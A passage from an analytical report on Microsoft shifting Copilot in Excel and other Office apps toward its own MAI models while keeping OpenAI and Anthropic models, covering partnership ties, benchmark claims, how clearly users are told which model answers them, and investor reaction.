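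The Excel change also seems unlikely to have been a threat, since Microsoft didn't announce it and then declined to comment. Suleyman's public statement in June that he wanted to eliminate the Anthropic bill looks much more like pressure on a supplier.

### The start of a break

Two July headlines suggested that Microsoft was leaving its partners, though both articles said that MAI handled only a small fraction of requests. Wheatley's headline said Microsoft was "reportedly ditching" the partners' models, and The Decoder's was *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*. The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) said that "none of this signals a full divorce."

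Within days of Bloomberg's story, Microsoft added OpenAI models, included them in default settings and formed new technical ties with the company. It would do the opposite if it were breaking with its partners.

On 9 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be the "preferred model" in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *OpenAI називає GPT 5.6 «бажаною моделлю» для Microsoft Copilot 365* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, OpenAI said it was glad to keep developing the partnership. The announcement is the closest thing to a public response from OpenAI, but it didn't explain what "preferred" means. According to Quartz (2026), TechCrunch noted that GPT-5.6 could be preferred even while Microsoft used MAI more. For example, Copilot could send simple requests to MAI and most others to GPT-5.6.

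Microsoft also began to let OpenAI run some of Copilot's models. In August 2025, tannerbriggs (2025) had assured customers in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that all of Copilot's OpenAI models ran in Azure and that OpenAI received none of their data. Eleven months later, Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that OpenAI would become a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. The setting that allows this was off at first, but Microsoft planned to turn it on on 24 July unless an administrator opted out.

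Tarre (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to get GPT-5.6 default model* that Microsoft uses GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API as well as running it on its own systems. Using the API gets Microsoft new models sooner. But OpenAI's systems receive the prompts sent through it, and Microsoft may have to pay for those tokens, which it doesn't when it runs GPT itself. In this respect, Microsoft became more dependent on OpenAI in the same month that it was said to be leaving.

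Anthropic doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the July story, and its models kept their place in Copilot. Microsoft's mid-2026 documentation states that a set of Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents in the Copilot app "exclusively use Anthropic's AI models". In September, rquickenden's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (2026) listed both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol for Cowork, so Cowork no longer seems to depend on Claude alone. rquickenden also wrote that Microsoft's own models were "coming soon", but the next additions, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, again came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reported in early October.

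There is better evidence of a growing rivalry over customers. SentiSense's *Microsoft Trains Sales Staff to Promote In-House AI Over Anthropic and OpenAI*, a post on an investor feed, says Microsoft coached its sales staff to emphasize the cost and security of its own models. One comparison presented Copilot as faster and more accurate than Claude in Office. If the report is right, some salespeople are arguing against Claude while Azure salespeople earn credit for selling it. Favoring Copilot makes sense because Microsoft keeps more of the money from a Copilot sale.

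Microsoft would also lose a lot in a real break. The Miami Herald, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion through 2030.

### A late repair of Microsoft's own research

Another view is that Microsoft left frontier research to OpenAI for too long and is now trying to catch up. The Next Web blames restrictions in the old OpenAI contract and says Nadella reportedly feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" if it relied too much on one partner.

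Microsoft planned to trail OpenAI, so the contract can't fully explain the gap between their models. Windows Central's *Microsoft adds Anthropic AI to Copilot 365* described Microsoft's in-house effort as "off-frontier" models, three to six months behind OpenAI's. Following is cheaper than leading because the leader pays for the experiments that fail.

Microsoft's shift looks much more like a repair than a cost cut, because the company is building models that go beyond the needs of routine work. A company that only wanted cheaper formulas would have stopped at MAI-Code-1-Flash, but Microsoft went on to build MAI-Code-2 for long programming jobs. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power.

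Microsoft's progress is less clear. A month after Suleyman's claim, Microsoft AI ranked MAI-Code-2 slightly behind GPT-6.1 Sol on its own measure. Suleyman may have meant an unreleased model or a different test.

Many observers distrust Microsoft's measurements. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) called the June results against Claude a milestone that neutral parties still needed to replicate. The Miami Herald's writer would treat any vendor's own benchmark with caution. The Decoder noted that human judges rated MAI-Thinking-1 well but that its benchmark results were weaker. Office Watch thinks Microsoft will need time to overcome its rivals' "huge headstart in expertise."

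The sceptics were right about June. According to Microsoft's figures, the gap had narrowed considerably by November, but it is hard to know by how much without an outside test.

### A downgrade for users

The Decoder warns that Copilot customers could pay the same for weaker AI so that Microsoft can lower its costs. Office Watch shares this worry and also objects to the secrecy, arguing that paying customers are entitled to know which model answers them.

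A cheaper model isn't necessarily worse for the user. If the accountant's loan calculator is correct, it hardly matters which model built it. The complaint is fair if quality fell and users either didn't know or couldn't avoid the drop.

Excel users aren't told clearly which model they are using. In August, Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Excel?* listed the choices as Auto, two GPT models and two Claude models. It didn't list MAI, although Microsoft AI had already confirmed that MAI was live. As of late November, Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* mentions only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and says that Auto chooses for the user. Most people would assume that Auto chooses from the models on the menu. Microsoft AI disclosed the change in a July blog post, but most Excel users are unlikely to have seen it.

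Copilot Chat also became less transparent for a time. In July, its menu replaced model names with "Auto", "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper", according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*.

Microsoft has been more open about outside models than about its own:

| Model in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Can Excel users select it? | Did Microsoft notify administrators? | Can administrators block it? |
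|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes | Yes, for example in PowerPoint | Yes |
| GPT run by OpenAI | Yes, though the menu doesn't say who runs it | Yes | Yes |
| MAI | No | No notice known | No clear control as of July |

This difference probably has more to do with data than with quality. In its notice about Claude in PowerPoint, Microsoft explains that another company will process the customer's data, which isn't true of a model that Microsoft makes and runs. tannerbriggs applied similar reasoning to model updates in general. Because updates don't change how Microsoft handles data, he advised customers against a new risk assessment, though he said account teams could help those whose own rules required one. Office Watch instead tells businesses to test each feature again. That seems wiser, since privacy commitments don't ensure that a model's formulas are correct.

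Users can avoid MAI in Excel by selecting GPT or Claude, but Copilot returns to the default after each session, and at work an administrator must have allowed Claude. Nobody can select MAI itself, so outsiders can't easily test it in Excel. They can compare Auto with GPT-5.6, but they can't tell which model Auto used.

No outside test seems to have compared Excel's answers before and after the change. Office Watch says the default setting, Auto, gives "noticeably weaker results" on financial models, but it published no measurements, and Auto might have been using a small OpenAI model rather than one of Microsoft's own. Office Watch also considers Auto good enough for simple formulas and summaries, which is consistent with Microsoft AI's claim of parity on common tasks.

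Microsoft's evidence doesn't settle the matter either. According to CRN, Nadella told investors in July that user satisfaction with Copilot had doubled over three quarters to a record high. That figure covers all of Copilot, and most of those three quarters came before Excel used MAI models.

Lundy advises IT departments to benchmark MAI on their own work, but small tests can miss a real decline. Suppose the old model got 90% of tasks right and the new one gets 85%. A company would need about 700 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 tasks each, the expected scores would be 18 and 17, and a one-task difference could easily be luck.

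Few companies that buy Copilot have commented publicly. CRN quoted Zac Paulson of ABM Technology Group, which sells Microsoft products. He praised Copilot's progress and the convenience of buying everything from Microsoft, but he wasn't talking about MAI. Large customers may have complained privately or not noticed anything.

Buyers who care about copyright have another reason to ask which model they are getting. The Decoder points out that Microsoft promotes MAI's training data as clean and commercially licensed, yet its technical report lists Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Courts haven't settled whether AI companies may train on such material. Other laboratories use it too, so MAI is no worse in this respect, but it may not be the safer choice Microsoft describes.

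The Decoder also thinks Microsoft might make MAI the standard model and charge extra for GPT and Claude. Users would then at least know what they were paying for. But anyone who kept paying the old price would lose access to GPT and Claude, which would be a downgrade even if MAI handled most tasks well.

### What investors thought

The July coverage focused on cost and quality and included little about Microsoft's share price, so it is unclear how investors reacted on the 7th. The savings were small, so there was little reason for the share price to move much.

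*TD Cowen Reiterates Buy On Microsoft* (Scott, 2026) reports that the investment bank TD Cowen kept its "Buy" rating on Microsoft in June, after the company presented its MAI models.

Microsoft's shares rose 14% after the July results. Bowman (2026), in *ii view*, attributed the rise to growth prospects. Revenue rose 18% that quarter and earnings per share rose 23%. Bowman writes for interactive investor, which sells share dealing and so benefits when people trade. Nadella mentioned the Excel model on that day's earnings call, but investors had much bigger news to react to.

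On 1 October, Wells Fargo added Microsoft to a list of its best ideas for the quarter. The bank set a price target well above the Wall Street average because it expected Azure and Copilot to do better than sceptics thought, according to *Wall Street Sees 40% Upside For Microsoft* (Jadeja, 2026). Banks like Wells Fargo and TD Cowen can earn money from trading and from the companies they cover, so their optimism deserves some caution.

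Suleyman's October claim to have beaten OpenAI's flagship model is a better test of whether investors care about MAI, because it didn't coincide with an earnings report. Ehsan writes that the market "barely flinched". Investors may have doubted the claim or thought a better model wouldn't change Microsoft's profits much. Two weeks later, the shares rose on strong earnings and 48% growth at Azure, Wheatley reported.

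If MAI's share of Copilot's work were large, Microsoft would have every reason to tell investors, and it hasn't.
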